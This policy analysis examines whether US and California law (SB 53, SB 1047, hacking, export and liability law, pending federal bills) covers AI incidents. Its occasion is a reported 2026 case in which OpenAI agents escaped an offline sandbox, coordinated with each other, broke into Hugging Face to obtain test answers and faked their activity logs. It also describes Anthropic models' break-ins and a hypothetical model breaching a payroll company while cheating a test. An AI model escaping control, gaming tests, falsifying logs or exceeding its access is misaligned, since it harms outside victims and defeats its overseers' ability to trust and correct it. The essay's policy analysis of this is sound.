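OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized activity to May. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much it mattered. A few days later the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI got a security alert on July 19 and disclosed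 its role on July 21. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, shut it down and announced it.

The model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had never planned to release, was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them more to a configuration mistake than to the models' aims, although one older model continued after working out that its target was real. Anthropic contacted the three affected organizations on July 27, about three months after the earliest incidents. Mission Local reports that Meta has since disclosed incidents too, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which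 OpenAI had not made public.

Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 could have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The act also makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as falling under this exception, but that is debatable because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have had to decide that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the investigators published their report 16 days after the hearing.

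Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the vetoed bill covered cases where a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

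### Does it act before harm?

A privacy-style system would mostly not set a minimum standard of safety. An FTC deception case needs a broken promise, and the state laws require companies to publish a plan without setting a minimum that it must achieve. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls what SB 53 collects "disclosure of intentions" and contrasts it with the release ban, audits and regulatory board in SB 1047.

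Companies also change their intentions. According to KQED, a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels. CSIS notes that in the index's 2025 edition, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

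American law does act before harm in other fields, usually by controlling a dangerous material.

### Laws on germs, uranium, hacking and exports

A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax or the Ebola virus must register with the federal government, which vets its staff and inspects its premises. The Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, along with genetic material that could produce certain viruses. Because these are all physical materials, a developer whose model could explain how to grow one of the pathogens doesn't have to register if it holds none of them.

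Criminal law covers information only if the person sharing it has a guilty mind. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that the teaching will be used for a violent crime. But a company with hundreds of millions of users rarely knows what any one of them intends.

Nuclear law goes further by barring anyone from holding significant amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium without a license. It also makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this secrecy rule to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere. The rule might apply to a model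 that could design a warhead, but no court has decided whether it does. The rule also does not require developers to find out what weapons information their models can produce.

Someone with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb would still need uranium, which is scarce and guarded. Someone with instructions for a pathogen would need equipment that many laboratories own, and a hacker would need only a computer. So existing law probably leaves the smallest gap for nuclear weapons and the largest for cyberattacks.

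The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have violated the act. But OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend the break-in, and prosecutors cannot charge a model. They would have a better case against a company that learned its agents were inside someone else's network and let them continue.

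A June 2026 export directive made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and also applied to its Mythos model, according to CSIS. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States much like sending it abroad. But it generally exempts technology that a company has published for everyone, and it doesn't cover a model that only Americans use on American servers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped them that May, just before companies had to comply.

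### Does it reach models used only inside a company?

SB 53 covers internal risk on paper by requiring large developers to send summaries of it to California's emergency office, Cal OES, which has a confidential channel for them. But the office sees only each company's summary of its own assessment, and the act gives the office no power to test the model.

Most other parts of the system depend on a model's release. To act, the FTC needs a statement the company made to its customers, and the federal government's voluntary reviews concern models that a company is preparing to give to others. Probably none of these checks would have covered the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. One of Anthropic's three incidents also involved a model that the company was using only for research.

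This is less of a problem in privacy law because its rights apply to the data a company holds, whether or not the company sells anything based on it. A Californian can ask a company what information it has about her, but outsiders have no similar right to ask what an unreleased model can do.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, instead of regulating particular models. It was mainly concerned that definitions based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly. The approach would also help with internal models, since an inspector could ask questions without waiting for a release.

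### Who sees the evidence?

Very few people see the incident reports. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it must first consider trade secrets and security, according to the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database. The public cannot obtain incident reports, summaries of internal risk or whistleblowers' reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025), a news organization that covers state government, notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it.

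The public learned a lot about the Hugging Face break-in, but only as much as OpenAI allowed. The company let METR and Redwood Research investigate the period from June 26 to July 13, although the first signs of trouble dated from May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which limits what a regulator can learn from their report. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and got little, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general has opened an investigation and may get more.

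At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argued that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Relying on whistleblowers makes it important to know how safe it is for employees to talk.

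### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing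 openly. Chan (2026) reported both accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* and found that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break an information policy while doing something useful for safety. Outsiders can't judge, because the company holds the evidence.

SB 53 might help the researchers less than expected. Its whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so talking to it probably does not count. A researcher who thinks the company is misleading its outside investigators can therefore safely tell a prosecutor, but perhaps not the investigators. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had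 narrowed who qualifies.

### Who can stop a model?

In 2026 OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence. Both companies acted responsibly, but nobody could have ordered them to do so.

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer in San Francisco discovers that an unreleased model has spent the weekend inside the network of a payroll company in Ohio, which has no frontier AI law. The model copied the names and Social Security numbers of 200,000 people while trying to cheat on a test, but nobody has been physically hurt.

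| Who might need to know | Must someone tell them? | Deadline | Could they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | None; March 16 if the incident qualified | No |
| New York and Illinois authorities | Probably not, for the same reason | None; March 4 in New York if it qualified | No |
| FTC | No | None | Only by persuading a judge |
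| Commerce Department | No | None | Not directly; it could restrict foreign nationals' access |
| Payroll company | Not under any frontier AI law | None | No, though it can disconnect its own network |
| The 200,000 people | Yes, by the payroll company, if identity theft is a real risk | 45 days after the company learns of the breach | No |

In this case, only the victim, the payroll company, faces a firm deadline. If the developer warns the company on March 4, Ohio's data breach law gives it until April 18 to notify the people affected. Every other state has a data breach law too. The frontier laws do not require the developer to give a prompt warning, though it has good reasons to do so, including the risk of a lawsuit.

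If the network belonged to a hospital and a patient was injured as a result, the developer would have to report the incident to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16, or within a day if lives were still in danger. Illinois would also require a report, but none of the three states could switch off the model.

Suppose instead that the developer kept testing the model because a competitor was ahead. California's attorney general could sue if the company had broken its own framework, but the remedy would be a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Commerce Department could bar foreign nationals from using the model, which might remove many of the company's own researchers but leave the rest at work. The White House could press the company through the voluntary accord. European officials could ask questions, as they have about the 2026 incidents. The European Commission was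 still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on December 6 (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Who has the expertise?

Finding out whether a model can help make a weapon requires access to the model, a lot of computing power and weapons experts. Much of the most sensitive knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons is classified, so a state office cannot easily hire people who have it. The California official who explained why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable works in the emergency office's homeland security division, which also handles many other threats.

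Ziosi and colleagues say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The pool of experts is small, as the job moves of people who worked on their report show. One writer has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI.

The federal government has more of the necessary knowledge, especially in its weapons laboratories, but CAISI has a small budget and depends on companies to cooperate. The FTC is expert in deceptive advertising but has little obvious reason to have expertise in viruses. New York's new office at least has steady funding, because the state charges developers for it.

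### Does it cover open-weight and foreign developers?

Coverage depends on how much computation a company used in training, which developers often don't disclose. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Newer models may well be above the threshold, but outsiders often can't confirm it.

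The threshold probably misses many of the models that worry people most. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million training its R1 model in 2025, although its total development cost seems to have been much higher. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered cheaper models trained on a larger model's outputs, but legislators removed that rule.

American officials can sue a foreign developer that does business in the United States, but they would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office. They have even less influence once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI expects that many models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

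One alternative is to regulate the suppliers of chips and cloud computing. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, but no enacted state law requires this. Chips and cloud services pass through a few companies, several of them American, so such a rule could affect developers that no state could reach directly. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules become blunter the earlier they apply in the supply chain. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer buys more easily than what the customer is building.

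### Can it compensate people after a catastrophe?

Privacy law has sometimes paid people well without requiring them to prove a loss, as in Facebook's $650 million Illinois settlement. Fines under the state frontier laws would go to the state, and the public cannot sue under them, so victims would have to rely on ordinary injury law.

Victims could argue that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies from claiming in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. That would help victims if an AI agent did the damage itself. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer would blame the terrorist, and the victims would have to show that the model's help made a difference. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind most cyberattacks cause.

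Even if victims won every claim in court, a developer might be unable to pay the full damages. If each death is valued at $13 million, the roughly 50 deaths at which California's definition of catastrophic risk starts would cost about $650 million, which a leading developer could pay. An outbreak that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, or 260 years of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

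Congress has dealt with this problem before, for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site, and to share the cost of any larger accident among themselves. The insurance and shared payments total roughly $16 billion, and in exchange the law caps the operators' liability at that amount. No similar fund exists for AI.

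### The case for leaving the system alone

Liability may deter developers better than any regulator when the victim knows who caused the damage and the developer can afford to pay for it, as in the Ohio break-in. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of, and insurers may demand audits before they cover it. The deterrent weakens as the damage grows, because a company worth $500 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $500 billion in damage or $13 trillion. Insurers would also have almost no past losses to base their prices on.

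Some recent evidence supports letting states experiment. CSIS calls the states "important test beds" and would like Congress to learn from them. Illinois is trying mandatory audits, New York has a new regulator, and California can see what was wrong with its reporting threshold. But a failed experiment with data deletion weakens the rights of one state's residents for a few years, while a model that escapes because California's rules were too mild would also harm people in Ohio, who had no vote on SB 53.

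Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which premature rules could entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence that lawmakers can use later. But the first large incident under SB 53 produced no required report, so the evidence came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from Hugging Face. Privacy law gives some support to the worry about entrenchment, since several old federal statutes have stayed in place long after technology overtook them. That worry is a stronger argument against fixed thresholds and detailed testing rules than against a duty to report escapes.

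### What the pending bills would close

The two most developed approaches in Congress would close different gaps.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Action before harm | Minimum requirements for frameworks | Federal safety standards and testing |
| Internal models | Emergency orders can cover internal use | Testing before internal use |
| Evidence | Reports of escapes even if nobody is hurt; audits and licensed verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
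| Power to stop | Temporary orders in an emergency | Block on release; emergency halts |
| Expertise | New office in Commerce, assisted by private verifiers | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Could stop publication in an emergency, but not recall copies | Could block publication, but not recall copies |
| Compensation | Fines | Liability for a model's unintended actions |

In the Ohio case, H.R. 9925 would probably require the developer to report to the Commerce Department, but the report might not lead to a halt. The secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and a break-in at a payroll company is not obviously one. The secretary would need further evidence, for example that the model could do the same to a power grid. Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before the company used it internally, and they might have noticed its habit of cheating.

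Either bill could work well against an American developer that still controls its model, but could do little about a copy that someone has already downloaded or a model trained entirely abroad, except perhaps by giving federal experts earlier warning. SAFE's liability rule would clarify who should pay for an AI agent's actions, but victims of a very large disaster would still need Congress to cover most of their losses.
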